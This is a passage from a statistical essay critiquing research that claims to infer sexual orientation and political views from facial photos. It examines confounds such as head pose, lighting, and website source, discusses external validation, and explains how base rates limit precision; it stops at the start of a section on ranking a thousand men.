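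Two later studies measured head angle. Leuner found that pitch (how far the head tilts up or down relative to the camera) correlated with orientation at .10 among women and .03 among men. If the angles follow bell curves, those correlations correspond to AUCs of about .56 and .52. In his 2022 dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?*, Dawei Wang (a different Wang) also found small differences in pitch. But he used the size of the angle without its direction, so his figures do not distinguish a camera held high from one held low.

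These numbers are too small to explain an AUC of .75 from the outline of men's faces. But they come from different photos, and in Leuner's data the outline was among the least useful parts of the face and the eyes were the most useful. Wang and Kosinski used Face++, which reports head angles for every photo it processes, to discard heads turned too far from the camera. They could use the same angles to check how well head position predicts sexual orientation in the photos they kept. Camera distance may also separate the classes, because it changes the apparent shape of a face, as Dawei Wang notes from earlier research on face recognition.

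Among men in Leuner's data, the sideways tilt of the head correlated with sexual orientation at .16, equivalent to an AUC of about .59. That is substantial when the full classifier reached only .68, so Leuner overstates his results when he concludes that head pose "is not correlated" with orientation. He tested each of the three head angles separately and acknowledges that together they might have predicted more.

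VGG-Face, the face-recognition network behind Wang and Kosinski's main model, also appears to retain passing details such as expression and pose, contrary to the claim that it ignores them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report an experiment by the researcher Tom White, who trained simple classifiers on the network's output. One distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time, and another picked out every face turned to the right in a set of 576 images. A network can be good at recognising a person in different poses and still include information about the pose in its output.

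### Covering the face

Dawei Wang repeated Wang and Kosinski's procedure on a new sample and then altered the photos to test which features the classifier relied on. He collected 76,181 profiles from a US dating site and kept white users aged 18 to 40 with clear, frontal portraits. He matched the gay and straight groups on age and number of photos, which left 10,340 women and 5,124 men. All the photos came from one site, so differences between websites cannot explain his results.

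He began with twelve measurements from Face++: six scores for facial expression, three for head angle, and one each for smiling, glasses and the eyes. Ten of them differed between lesbians and straight women, and six between gay and straight men. Gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses in their photos and less likely to smile. Together, the twelve measurements predicted sexual orientation with an AUC of .61 for women and .55 for men.

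Next, he covered the centre of each photo with a rectangle and retrained the classifier on what was left. He did this 29 times with larger and larger rectangles, until only a thin border remained. In a separate series, he shrank the photos until each was a single patch of colour. The table gives some of the results, with the scores for each person's photos averaged.

| What the classifier had to work with | AUC, women | AUC, men |
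|---|---|---|
| The whole cropped photo | .70 | .66 |
| The photo with its central half covered | .62 | .60 |
| A border making up 3% of the photo | .54 | .57 |
| The photo shrunk to 44 by 44 pixels | .70 | .67 |
| The photo shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels | .62 | .59 |
| One patch of average colour | .53 | .56 |

The border results show that the face isn't all that matters. A strip around the edge of a cropped portrait may show hair, clothing, a wall or the sky, but not the shape of the nose. The AUCs are low, though, and Dawei Wang makes them sound higher by converting them into "large effect sizes". For men, he converts the border's AUC of .568 into an effect of 1.07 standard deviations by comparing it with a random classifier. An AUC of .568 corresponds to a gap of about .24 standard deviations between gay and straight men's scores, which psychologists normally call small.

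The centre of the photo evidently carries information too, since covering it lowered the AUC for women from .70 to .62. If the covered and uncovered parts were unrelated, the triangle rule would give the covered part alone an AUC of about .67 for women and .63 for men. Covering the face can separate its contribution from the background's, but the covered part includes make-up, glasses, beards and smiles as well as facial structure, and the test can't separate these. Dawei Wang makes the same point and considers dating photos unfit for answering questions about facial structure.

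Dawei Wang's brightness measurements are more directly relevant to the hormone explanation. Wang and Kosinski had noticed that the composite straight man had darker skin, and cited research in which testosterone stimulated the cells that make skin pigment. Dawei Wang measured the brightness of the face and the background separately, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| | Straight men | Gay men | Straight women | Lesbians |
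|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | .426 | .443 | .447 | .440 |
| Background | .397 | .415 | .359 | .348 |

Gay men's photos were brighter than straight men's by nearly the same amount in the face and the background, and lesbians' photos were darker than straight women's in both. Testosterone cannot change the brightness of a background, so lighting, editing or choice of location, which would affect the whole picture, are better explanations. A small difference in skin tone could also exist. In the survey, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that men attracted only to women were 29% more likely than other men to work outdoors, which could explain such a difference without hormones.

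### When each class has its own website

Leuner's study is often cited as a successful replication, and he did find that models could predict the labels in a new dataset. However, the way he collected the photos created a serious source confound. His first dating site, Site A, had too few gay users, so he added a site for gay men (Site B) and a site for lesbians (Site C). These are the numbers of photos he downloaded:

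| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 11,030 | 104,198 | – |
| Straight men | 72,818 | – | – |
| Lesbians | 5,951 | – | 75,768 |
| Straight women | 292,588 | – | – |

Every straight person's photo came from Site A, while 90% of the gay men's photos and 93% of the lesbians' came from elsewhere. A program that identified the website perfectly, without using any information about sexual orientation, would rank every man from Site B above every man from Site A. With *p* = .904 and *q* = 0, the formula for yes/no differences gives an AUC of .5 + .904/2 = .95 for men. The same calculation gives .96 for women.

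This assumes that the final dataset had the same mix of sites as the downloads. Leuner does not report the final mix, but his reviewers drew photos at random from each category until they had approved about 5,000. The mix should therefore be similar unless photos from one site failed the checks much more often. The final dataset had 20,910 photos of more than 15,000 people, according to his table of users. Two of his tables are inconsistent about which group of men had 5,706 photos and which had 4,666. The larger number must be for the gay men, because there were 4,738 of them and each had at least one photo.

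With one photo per person, the actual AUCs were .68 for men and .77 for women. They are far below .95, so the classifier was not a perfect site detector. But an imperfect one would be enough. Suppose a program ranks a Site B photo above a Site A photo with probability *s*, and can only guess when both photos come from Site A. Its AUC for men is

.904*s* + .096 × .5

This equals .68 when *s* is .70. For women, the program would need to distinguish Site C from Site A with an AUC of .79. A program could reach those levels without using any technical trace of the website, because the sites' users may differ in age, nationality and ethnicity. Leuner included mostly white and Asian people from many countries and did not balance the classes by ethnicity.

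He did not balance them by age either. The median age was 24 for gay men and 26 for straight men. Judging by the spread he reports, if one gay man and one straight man were picked at random, guessing that the younger was gay would be right about 61% of the time. Wang and Kosinski removed this clue by matching on age, as did Dawei Wang.

Leuner shrank each photo to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. This removes the shape of every facial feature, but the AUC was still .63 for men and .72 for women. Dawei Wang tried the same size, so the two datasets can be compared on one photo per person.

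| | Leuner, women | Leuner, men | Dawei Wang, women | Dawei Wang, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cropped photo | .77 | .68 | .69 | .64 |
| 25 coloured squares | .72 | .63 | .57 | .56 |

The 25 squares did nearly as well as the whole face in Leuner's data, but only slightly better than chance in Dawei Wang's single-site data. A source confound would produce this pattern, because sites that process photos differently or attract people with different skin tones would differ in average colour. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of source, though, because the methods also differed. Leuner gave the colours directly to a regression, while Wang enlarged the blurred photos and passed them through VGG-Face, which may have lost some colour information.

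Leuner mentions that dating sites may compress images in different ways and that a model could easily detect the traces. He offers this as one possible reason his model worked on blurred photos, but he doesn't connect it to his classes having come from different sites, and he reports no scores by site. He suggests instead that the model did better on women because some of the straight women were transgender, which may also be true.

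Leuner could have run a simple check by comparing the scores of gay and straight users within Site A. If the final sample kept the original mix, it had about 550 photos of gay men and 370 of lesbians from that site. An AUC near .68 for the men would have shown that the website was not responsible, while one near .50 would have shown that the model had learned little beyond differences between the websites.

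### Balancing beards and glasses

Leuner controlled for two other possible explanations, one of which was facial hair. In his photos, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair. He selected 1,969 photos of men with facial hair and 1,969 of men without it from each class, and retrained the model. The AUC was .67, almost the same as before. He correctly concluded that facial hair alone was not responsible for the result.

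The result does not show that the model ignored beards, because it is also compatible with the model having used them fully. A difference of 13 percentage points gives an AUC of .565 on its own. By the triangle rule, a classifier that used this cue fully would fall from .68 to .67 after losing it, while one that never used it would stay at .68.

The test for glasses was even less informative because it covered only men. About 20% of both gay and straight men in the dataset wore glasses, so glasses couldn't have helped the classifier tell them apart. Among women, glasses appeared in 20% of lesbians' photos and 4% of straight women's, a difference that gives an AUC of .58 by itself. Leuner left women out of the test because so few straight women wore glasses.

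Leuner also tested whether changing a person's presentation changed the label. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors had each photographed themselves in two styles, varying the camera angle, glasses, and make-up or facial hair to look more stereotypically gay or straight. With their permission, Leuner ran all six portraits through his three models: his main model, one based on facial measurements, and one based on blurred photos. Each model gave both portraits of each person the same label. He calculates the chance of this as 1 in 512, assuming that the models are independent and each label is a coin toss.

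That assumption is too generous. The three models learned from the same photos, and a model that labels nearly everyone straight would give the same person the same label almost every time. The paired portraits also had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes, as Leuner acknowledges. The experiment is evidence against the idea that glasses or a new camera angle will reliably change a person's label, but a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold. Reporting the six scores and repeating the experiment with a few hundred people would reveal much more.

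### Do gay people post better photos?

Psychologists were arguing about a similar confound in studies of human judges before anyone trained a classifier on dating photos. *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (Cox, Devine and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments on "gaydar", the supposed ability to recognise gay people by sight. The judges guessed better than chance from photos in online personal ads, but the gay men and lesbians had posted better-quality photos than the straight people. Once the researchers controlled for photo quality, the judges could no longer tell who was gay, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where they did the work. Cox and colleagues concluded that orientation "is not visible from the face".

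In *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016) replied that this confound was peculiar to one set of photos. They had published 61 studies of such judgements since 2007, using 13 sets of photos from the internet and others from laboratories. They asked at least 30 people to rate the quality of the photos in each internet set on a scale from 1 to 7. Eight sets showed no significant difference in quality. In four of the other five, the straight people's photos were rated higher.

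They then used an image-quality algorithm to check the exact photos in each of the 61 studies. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in quality between photos of gay and straight people in 57 studies. Three of the remaining four differed in the direction that Cox's team had found, and all three used the same set of photos. Rule and colleagues also object that the quality-matched comparison used far fewer photos than most studies, which would make it easy to miss a modest ability.

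Photo quality is not a convincing explanation for human judges' success across all the sets of photos. Judges who assume that gay men post better pictures would do well on some sets and badly on others. Eleven of the 61 studies also used photos of gay and straight men taken in a laboratory under identical conditions, and the men didn't know in advance that they would be photographed. This rules out the choice of photo and differences in camera or lighting as explanations, but not haircuts, beards or expressions.

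The same figures are more worrying for a trained classifier, which learns from the labels whether good photos go with gay or straight people in its own dataset. Rule and colleagues averaged across the 13 sets, which lets differences in opposite directions cancel out, but a model trained on one set could use whatever difference that set contained, in either direction.

In one set of lesbians and straight women, for example, the average quality rating was 3.07 for the lesbians' photos and 4.45 for the straight women's. If the ratings are normally distributed, photo quality alone could separate the two groups with an AUC of about .83. The same calculation gives AUCs of .63 to .70 for the other four sets with significant differences. Researchers who train a classifier should therefore report how well photo quality alone predicts their labels, even though other datasets may show no difference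 in quality.

In the blurring experiment, Dawei Wang shrank his photos to 44 by 44 pixels without lowering the AUC for either sex, so his classifier did not need sharp detail. Resolution and fine compression marks are therefore unlikely to explain his results, but lighting, framing and colour still could.

People's choice of photos can help separate the classes even if every photo is equally good. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an early study using social media in which judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy. When the researchers used Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted, accuracy fell to 52%. The drop is consistent with people signaling their orientation through the pictures they choose, although friends also choose which pictures to post.

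### What this leaves of the hormone theory and the privacy warning

Evidence about presentation weakens the argument that a high AUC supports prenatal hormone theory. Wang and Kosinski's argument assumes that the classifier relies on facial structure and that the composites differ because the faces do. Lighting, expression and grooming could also produce both the high AUC and the differences between composites. A survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also provides better explanations for some of Wang and Kosinski's examples. Wang and Kosinski suggested that the composite gay man's fainter beard might reflect low exposure to androgens. In the survey, men under 31 who were attracted only to women were 75% more likely than other men under 31 to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but there was no such gap among men in their forties. Fashion explains this difference between generations more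 easily than hormones do.

The theory could still be true. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say their results do not disprove a physiological basis for orientation, and Rule and colleagues cite studies that found differences in facial shape between gay and straight people. A better test would recruit people in the same way regardless of orientation, cover their hair, and take standardised photos or three-dimensional scans from a fixed distance. If a classifier could predict orientation from those images, that would be good evidence of a difference in facial structure. It would not identify the cause, because diet, weight and habitual expression also affect faces, and nobody would have measured the participants' hormones before birth.

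The privacy warning depends much less on this dispute. If an employer can use a program to infer that a man is probably gay, the man is exposed whether the program relied on his glasses or his jaw. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues agree that the privacy concerns remain, though they see mass surveillance as the underlying problem, whatever technology is used. Dawei Wang argues that presentation makes the danger worse because people cannot protect themselves by blurring or covering their faces, but his own figures suggest that doing so would protect them considerably. The border of a photo alone gave an AUC of .54 to .57, which reveals very little about any one person, and covering half of the photo removed about 41% of the classifier's advantage over chance for women and 37% for men.

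A source confound is different because it also weakens the privacy warning. A man may have the same beard and glasses in photos on another website, but that site may have different image compression and a different mix of ages and nationalities. If Leuner's model mainly relied on differences between the three sites, its AUC of .68 is a poor guide to the risk for men whose photos come from elsewhere.

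## Testing the classifier outside its own dataset

Testing the finished model on photos from elsewhere shows directly whether it works on them. In a replication, researchers instead collect new data and train a new model, as Leuner and Dawei Wang did, and that model can learn whatever separates the classes in the new dataset. If smokers on one site tend to wear hats and smokers on another tend to have beards, a model trained on either site will do well on that site's photos but fail on the other's.

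### What a sound test needs

Both classes have to come from the new source, because comparing smokers from a new site with non-smokers from the old one would confound smoking status with source.

The labels in the outside dataset should come from a different procedure, because a second dating site with the same form would repeat the errors of the first. Asking people in a survey would be better than reading the partner field on another site. But the new labels must still describe the same attribute, or a low score could simply mean that the researchers measured something else.

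The researchers must not adjust the model's weights or threshold to fit the new data. Suppose a model has an AUC of .80 and, at its chosen threshold, correctly identifies 70% of gay men and wrongly flags 25% of straight men as gay. On a site with brighter photos, every score might rise by half a standard deviation. The AUC would still be .80, but the same threshold would now flag 43% of straight men. Researchers should therefore report the error rates at the original threshold along with the AUC.

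Researchers should score each subgroup separately, since a model can work for men and fail for women, or work only for young people. Many studies have too few people for this. When the AUC is near .75, the margin of error is about ±.07 with 100 people in each class and about ±.14 with 25 in each class.

Training a second model on the new data provides a useful comparison. If the original model scores .60 on the new site and the second model scores .80, the original has failed to transfer. If both score .60, the attribute may be harder to predict on that site, or the new labels may be worse.

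### Human judges as a yardstick

Wang and Kosinski knew that photos from a dating site might be unusually revealing, so they ran two checks. In one, people judged sexual orientation from the same photos, with an AUC of .61 for men and .54 for women. Wang and Kosinski say this is no better than judges did in earlier studies with standardised laboratory photos, and conclude that the dating photos were not especially revealing, "at least, not to humans".

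That qualification makes the argument much weaker. The study's main finding is that the model does much better than people on these photos, with an AUC of .81 for men with one photo each. The model must be using information that the judges missed or misread, so their low scores cannot show that the photos lack it.

The triangle rule gives a rough estimate of how well the model would do without the cues the judges used. If the model used all of those cues, and they were unrelated to the rest of its information, removing them would lower its AUC for men only from .81 to .80 and leave its AUC for women at .71. Nearly all of the model's success would then come from information that did not help the judges, and the check cannot show whether that information comes from jawbones or lighting.

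The judges also had a harder task because they did not have thousands of labelled examples to learn from. They could not discover patterns such as the slightly brighter photos of gay men in Dawei Wang's sample. Letting them study labelled photos first would have made the comparison fairer.

Even the comparison with earlier studies is open to dispute. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which judges did no better than chance when the researchers controlled pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. If those are the right studies to compare with, a score of .61 for men suggests the dating photos were more revealing than laboratory photos.

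### Gay men from Facebook, straight men from the dating site

In the other check, Wang and Kosinski ran their model on new photos, the Facebook pictures of 918 gay men. When they paired these men with straight men from the dating site, the model told the two apart 74% of the time. When they paired them with gay men from that site, it did so only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Wang and Kosinski interpret the 53% as a sign that the model responds to sexual orientation rather than to the website. Gay men from the two sites received similar scores, so whether a photo came from Facebook does not seem to have mattered much. If so, the 74% looks like a successful test on new people.

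The test included no straight Facebook users, so nobody knows what scores they would have received. The table shows three possibilities that are compatible with the 74% and the 53%, assuming that scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Average score of straight men on Facebook | AUC for gay and straight men on Facebook |
|---|---|
| Same as straight men on the dating site | .74 |
| Halfway between straight dating-site men and gay Facebook men | .63 |
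| Same as gay men on Facebook | .50 |

For the last row to be correct, moving from the dating site to Facebook would have to raise straight men's scores by almost exactly the difference between gay and straight men on the dating site. That would be a coincidence, so the 53% is some evidence against that explanation. The middle row doesn't require such a close match, because a moderate effect of the website and a moderate effect of orientation could add up to the same scores.

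The test identified gay men partly by the gay-themed pages they had liked. This meets the requirement for labels produced by a different method, but it again selects men who were open about being gay. The test included no women, for whom the model had already performed worse.

Kosinski and Wang later wrote that the model "achieved comparable accuracy" on the Facebook sample, which a reader would take to mean that it had separated gay from straight Facebook users. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have a different objection, which would apply even if it had: people choose their own pictures on both sites, so a model that relies on self-presentation should work on both. They think the important comparison is between photos people post of themselves and photos taken under standardised conditions.

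### Politics in a million profile pictures

Kosinski later ran both kinds of comparison for political orientation. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used one self-chosen photo from each of 1,085,795 people. Of these, 977,777 were users of a dating site in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, and the site supplied their data. The other 108,018 were American Facebook users who had volunteered their profiles after taking an online personality test.

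The labels on the dating site came from a multiple-choice question about politics. Kosinski kept the users who had chosen "conservative", "liberal" or the "very" version of either, and left out centrists, libertarians, people who did not know and a few smaller groups. The excluded groups made up about half of the users. The Facebook labels were stricter. To count as conservative, a person had to say so in their profile, agree that they tended to vote for conservative candidates, and disagree that they tended to vote for liberal ones.

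The method was much the same as in the 2018 study. Kosinski trained one logistic regression on each of the four samples and tested it on all four. These are the AUCs, with bold type where the training and test people came from the same sample:

| Tested on | Trained on dating site, US | Trained on dating site, Canada | Trained on dating site, UK | Trained on Facebook, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating site, US | **.72** | .68 | .65 | .69 |
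| Dating site, Canada | .68 | **.71** | .63 | .65 |
| Dating site, UK | .67 | .65 | **.70** | .66 |
| Facebook, US | .71 | .66 | .65 | **.73** |

This is a much better external test than the one in the 2018 study. Every test sample includes both classes, the Facebook labels came from a different procedure, and the model trained on the dating site can be compared with one trained on Facebook. The dating-site model reached .71 on Facebook, only .02 below the Facebook-trained model.

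Across the table, the AUC averages .715 within a sample and .665 between samples, so the models lost nearly a quarter of their advantage over guessing when tested on a new sample. Kosinski gives the average between samples as .68, slightly higher than the average calculated from his table. Only the comparisons with Facebook involve a second website. Facebook may also have been an easier test, because its sample included only people whose answers were consistently partisan.

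A model can transfer well because it has learned a pattern that holds everywhere, such as women and younger people being more often liberal. On the US dating site, women made up 72% of liberals and 60% of conservatives, so gender alone predicts political orientation with an AUC of .56. Kosinski therefore recalculated the results using only pairs of people of the same gender and ethnicity and nearly the same age. The AUCs fell to .68, .68 and .65 for the American, Canadian and British dating-site users, and to .71 for Facebook users.

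Face++ supplied the demographic information for this matching. Its age estimates correlated with users' stated ages at only .65, so some pairs must have differed in age by more than the matching allowed. The effect was probably small, because the AUC was also .71 for a subset of Facebook users whom Kosinski matched on stated age and gender and on ethnicity as judged by a research assistant. These demographic controls apply only to tests within a sample. The table above has none, so it does not show how much of the transfer between websites depends on age, gender and ethnicity.

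Kosinski also measured several aspects of presentation on Facebook. Head angle predicted politics with an AUC of .58, emotional expression with .57, and facial hair and glasses with .51 to .52. Together they reached .59. By the triangle rule, removing them would lower the model's AUC only from .73 to about .72. He did not measure make-up, lighting or camera distance, and he accepts that a wider range of such features, measured better, might account for the whole result.

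His defence of the dating-site labels is weaker. He repeats the argument that people have little reason to mislead possible partners, and adds that the classifier's high accuracy supports the labels. The second argument is circular, because a classifier can score well by reproducing a bias in its labels.

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, pointed out that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a photo led a model to classify someone as left-wing or right-wing. They argued that without such a map, researchers could not confirm that the face itself was relevant.

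### Taking away the make-up

Kosinski told PsyPost, in *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, that much of the signal about politics, sexual orientation and personality in profile pictures "likely comes from self-presentation", including expression, head angle and other choices. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) used laboratory photos in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* to find out what signal would remain without those choices.

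The researchers recruited 591 participants, with an average age of 22, at a private American university. Participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair and wiped their faces until no make-up came off. The researchers pulled the participants' hair back, placed a camera at eye level and a fixed distance away, and asked for a neutral expression. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it to the face.

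The labels came from a survey in which participants answered five questions about their voting habits and their general, social and economic views. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one score. They kept moderates in the sample, which leaned liberal overall. Before training the model, they removed the part of each score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict.

| | 2021 study | 2024 study |
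|---|---|---|
| People | 1,085,795 users of a dating site or Facebook | 591 people recruited at a university |
| Photos | Chosen by the users | Taken in a laboratory |
| Labels | Liberal or conservative, with the middle left out | Score from five survey questions |
| Demographic control | Matched pairs | Adjusted scores |
| Result with that control | AUC of .65 to .71 | Correlation of .22 |

The correlation between predicted and reported politics was .22 (95% confidence interval .15 to .30), so the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in people's scores. If predicted and reported politics are both normally distributed, the model would rank a member of the more conservative half of the population above a member of the more liberal half about 60% of the time.

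Kosinski and colleagues compare their result with the 2021 study, whose AUC of .72 they convert to a correlation of .38. The equivalent laboratory figure, without demographic controls, is .21. They suggest that the correlation fell both because the training sample was smaller and because self-presentation was removed. The two figures come from different comparisons, since the 2021 study left out people in the middle, so the drop does not show that self-presentation supplied nearly half of the correlation.

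The two results can be compared by supposing that the laboratory study had kept only the most conservative 27% and the most liberal 23% of people, the shares of dating-site users who chose those labels. If everyone else on the site falls in between, a correlation of .22 corresponds to an AUC of about .66, compared with the 2021 figure of .68 for demographically matched Americans on the dating site. Presentation may therefore have contributed less to the political result than the fall from .38 to .21 implies. However, the confidence interval runs from .61 to .71, and a larger laboratory sample might have produced a better model.

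The laboratory result is hard to explain by grooming or camera work. Kosinski and colleagues also tested some of the remaining explanations and found that neither the colour of people's eyes and cheeks nor Face++'s ratings of six emotions predicted politics better than chance. They then masked one small square of the photos at a time. The predictions changed most when the square covered the eyes, eyebrows, bridge of the nose, upper lip or corners of the mouth, and barely changed when it covered the background or hair.

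However, a face wipe doesn't undo every choice people make about their appearance. They can pluck their eyebrows, for example, and the eyebrows were among the areas the model used. The control for ethnicity had only two categories, white and non-white. The correlation was the same among white participants alone, which reduces the concern, but white Americans of different ancestry may differ in both politics and appearance. The only facial measurement clearly related to politics was the size of the lower face, which was slightly smaller in liberals and predicted political orientation with a correlation of only .11.

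A stable feature need not be inborn. Kosinski and colleagues describe several ways a face and a political outlook could become linked. Diet, sunlight and years of smiling change faces, people treat each other differently according to looks, and genes or family income might influence both looks and politics. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### One rating or eleven

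The 2024 study also tests the reasoning behind the 2018 human-judge check. Kosinski and colleagues showed the laboratory photos to online workers, each of whom rated the politics of five people. With one rating per photo, the correlation between the ratings and the participants' own answers was .02, no better than guessing. The algorithm reached .22 on the same photos. Poor human performance therefore does not prove that a photo lacks cues a machine can use.

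The abstract nevertheless reports a correlation of .21 for human raters, almost the same as the algorithm's. That figure comes from averaging eleven ratings per photo, which was possible for only 145 of the 591 photos. It was the highest of fifteen results, with a confidence interval from .05 to .36. The correlation was .10 with eight ratings and .02 with thirteen.

Averaging cannot account for so large an improvement. When *k* people rate each photo, and a single rating has a correlation of *r* with the truth, the average of their ratings can have a correlation of at most

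*r* × √*k*

provided that the raters' errors do not tend to cancel each other out. With *r* = .02 and *k* = 11, the limit is about .07. The rest of the .21 must come from differences between the 145 photos and the full set, and with so few photos those could easily be chance. People may have some ability to judge politics from a neutral face, but this experiment does not show that they match the algorithm.

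### From the laboratory to parliament

For their external test, Kosinski and colleagues applied a model trained on the laboratory photos of white participants to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, without retraining it. They labeled each politician liberal or conservative based on party.

| Politicians | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,401 | .13 |
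| United States | 1,826 | .15 |
| United Kingdom | 1,024 | .08 |
| Canada | 551 | .15 |
| Women | 678 | .12 |
| Men | 2,721 | .10 |
| White | 3,037 | .12 |
| Black | 204 | .26 |

This test meets all four requirements, and the correlation was above zero in every subgroup. It is also impressive that a model trained on neutral young faces worked at all on smiling, middle-aged ones. But the effect is small. If the two classes are about equal in size, a correlation of .13 corresponds to an AUC of about .57, and the AUC for British politicians would be about .55.

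The choice of politicians is awkward because Kosinski and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for the same choice. Conservative voters may prefer candidates with a certain look, so politicians' faces could differ by party even if voters' faces did not. The labels also changed from general political outlook to party membership, which could have lowered the correlation. A second group of ordinary people, photographed in another laboratory and given the same five questions, would have avoided both problems.

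Together, the two studies make it likely that faces carry a weak political signal that does not depend on make-up, beards or camera angle. They do not show the same for sexual orientation. The 2018 study's model had a higher AUC for men than either political model, and it was trained on photos that the users had chosen themselves. Political results from standardised photos cannot show how much of the sexual orientation result came from presentation.

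### Depression on Twitter and Reddit

Text classifiers are easier to test externally than face classifiers because many research groups have built datasets for the same few conditions. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on data from one social media platform and tested them on data from another. Their released code lists five datasets, two from Twitter and three from Reddit. All five rely on substitutes for a diagnosis.

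Harrigian and colleagues found a "substantial loss" in performance when they moved a model between platforms, and several confounds that could lead researchers to overestimate performance within a single dataset. Their results agree with two other studies. Ernala and colleagues' Twitter-trained models failed on clinically diagnosed patients, and Cohen and Ruths's political classifiers did worse on a different kind of user.

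Newer language models have not removed the problem. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports tests of four models on posts from Kaggle, Reddit and Twitter. The AUC for each condition measures how well a model separates posts in that class from all others.

| Condition | Tested on | AUC, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
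| Anxiety | Reddit | .69 to .71 |
| Depression | Reddit | .60 to .63 |
| Stress | Twitter | .52 to .54 |

For stress on Twitter, RoBERTa, one of the four models, could not be distinguished from guessing (confidence interval .49 to .55). Each model's AUC differed significantly between every pair of platforms, and the gap was larger between Kaggle and Twitter than between Reddit and Twitter.

Part of the loss may come from the labels, because the researchers had to match each condition to whatever categories the new datasets offered. For anxiety on Reddit, they used comments labeled with emotions such as fear and nervousness. The researchers suggest that these partly overlap with clinical anxiety, which may be why the models did best there. But someone can write a nervous comment before an exam without having an anxiety disorder, and a model that correctly ignored it would be marked wrong.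 Training a model on the new labels would show how predictable they are, and therefore how much of the loss is a failure to transfer.

### Reading the result

A score on an external dataset is most informative when the dataset includes both classes and enough people in each subgroup, and the model was frozen before testing. Even then, each result has more than one possible explanation.

| Outcome | Likely meaning | What to check next |
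|---|---|---|
| The score holds in every group | The model relies on something that both sources share | Whether it survives matching on demographics and standardised photos, since both sources may share a confound |
| The score falls in every group | Part of the original score depended on the first dataset | Whether a model trained on the new data does better; if not, the new labels may be worse or measure something else |
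| The score falls for one group only | The original figure does not apply to that group | How many of its members were in the training and test data, and whether their labels are less reliable |

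## Turning a reported accuracy into a claim about a population

The AUC does not depend on the relative sizes of the classes, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Estimating how it would perform in a population also requires a threshold and the base rate.

### From two hit rates to precision

Gelman and colleagues use an example in which 4% of US adults are gay, everyone else is straight, and a classifier is right about 90% of the people in each group. In a population of 10,000, the numbers are:

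| | People | Flagged as gay | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Straight | 9,600 | 960 | 8,640 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,320 | 8,680 |

Only 360 of the 1,320 people flagged are gay, so the precision is 27%. The classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but the straight group is 24 times larger. To get a general formula, let *p* be the base rate, *α* the share of gay people the classifier gets right, and *β* the share of straight people it gets right. It correctly flags a share *pα* of the population and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*), so

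precision = *pα* / [*pα* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*)]

Precision is above 50% only if the correct flags outnumber the wrong ones. This requires *β* > 1 − *pα*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, *α* is the sensitivity and *β* is the specificity. With a base rate of 4%, even a classifier that flagged every gay person would have to classify nearly 96% of straight people correctly to reach 50% precision.

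Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a version that is easier to do in your head:

odds that a flagged person is gay = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *α*/(1 − *β*)

Here the odds start at 1 to 24, and a flag multiplies them by .9/.1, or nine. The result is 9 to 24, which is again a precision of 27%. In a dataset with equal classes, the same flag would turn odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, a precision of 90%.

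The psychologist William Cox made the same argument about human judges two years before the Stanford study became public. Lowe (2015), in *The science of stereotyping*, quotes his example of a world where all gay men and 10% of straight men wear pink shirts. If 5% of men are gay, anyone who assumes that a man in a pink shirt is gay will be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

The formula also works on real data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports tests of one detector on three pools of data tied to US economic announcements. Its precision averaged 95.5% in two pools where positive cases made up 100% and 82% of the data. In the third pool, where positive cases made up 10.5%, precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% the formula had predicted.

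The same correction applies to individual scores. Kosinski and Wang describe their classifier as giving each person "a probability of being gay", but it learned those probabilities from classes of equal size. A score of .9 means odds of 9 to 1 in such a dataset, which corresponds to a probability of 40% at a base rate of 7% and 27% at a base rate of 4%. Gelman and colleagues see nothing wrong with training on equal classes if an adjustment for the base rate follows. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) adds that scores that match observed frequencies in one test set may not match them when the mix of classes changes.

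Gelman and colleagues' figure of 90% is higher than Wang and Kosinski's results support. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread in each class, a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of each class has an AUC of about .965. Under the same assumption, Wang and Kosinski's AUC of .91 for men with five photos corresponds to correctly classifying 83% of each class, and their AUC of .81 for men with one photo corresponds to 73%. At a base rate of 4%, precision would be 17% with five photos and 10% with one.

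A stricter threshold can raise precision, but it misses more people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent reoffending, estimates that a tool with an AUC of .70 has a precision of about 70% when half of the people reoffend, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do. Under the bell-curve model, reaching these levels of precision requires thresholds that miss most of the people who reoffend.

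### Ranking a thousand men

Wang and Kosinski tested their model at a lower base rate. They simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using men with at least five photos, for whom the AUC was .91. They ranked the men by score and counted how many at the top of the list were gay.

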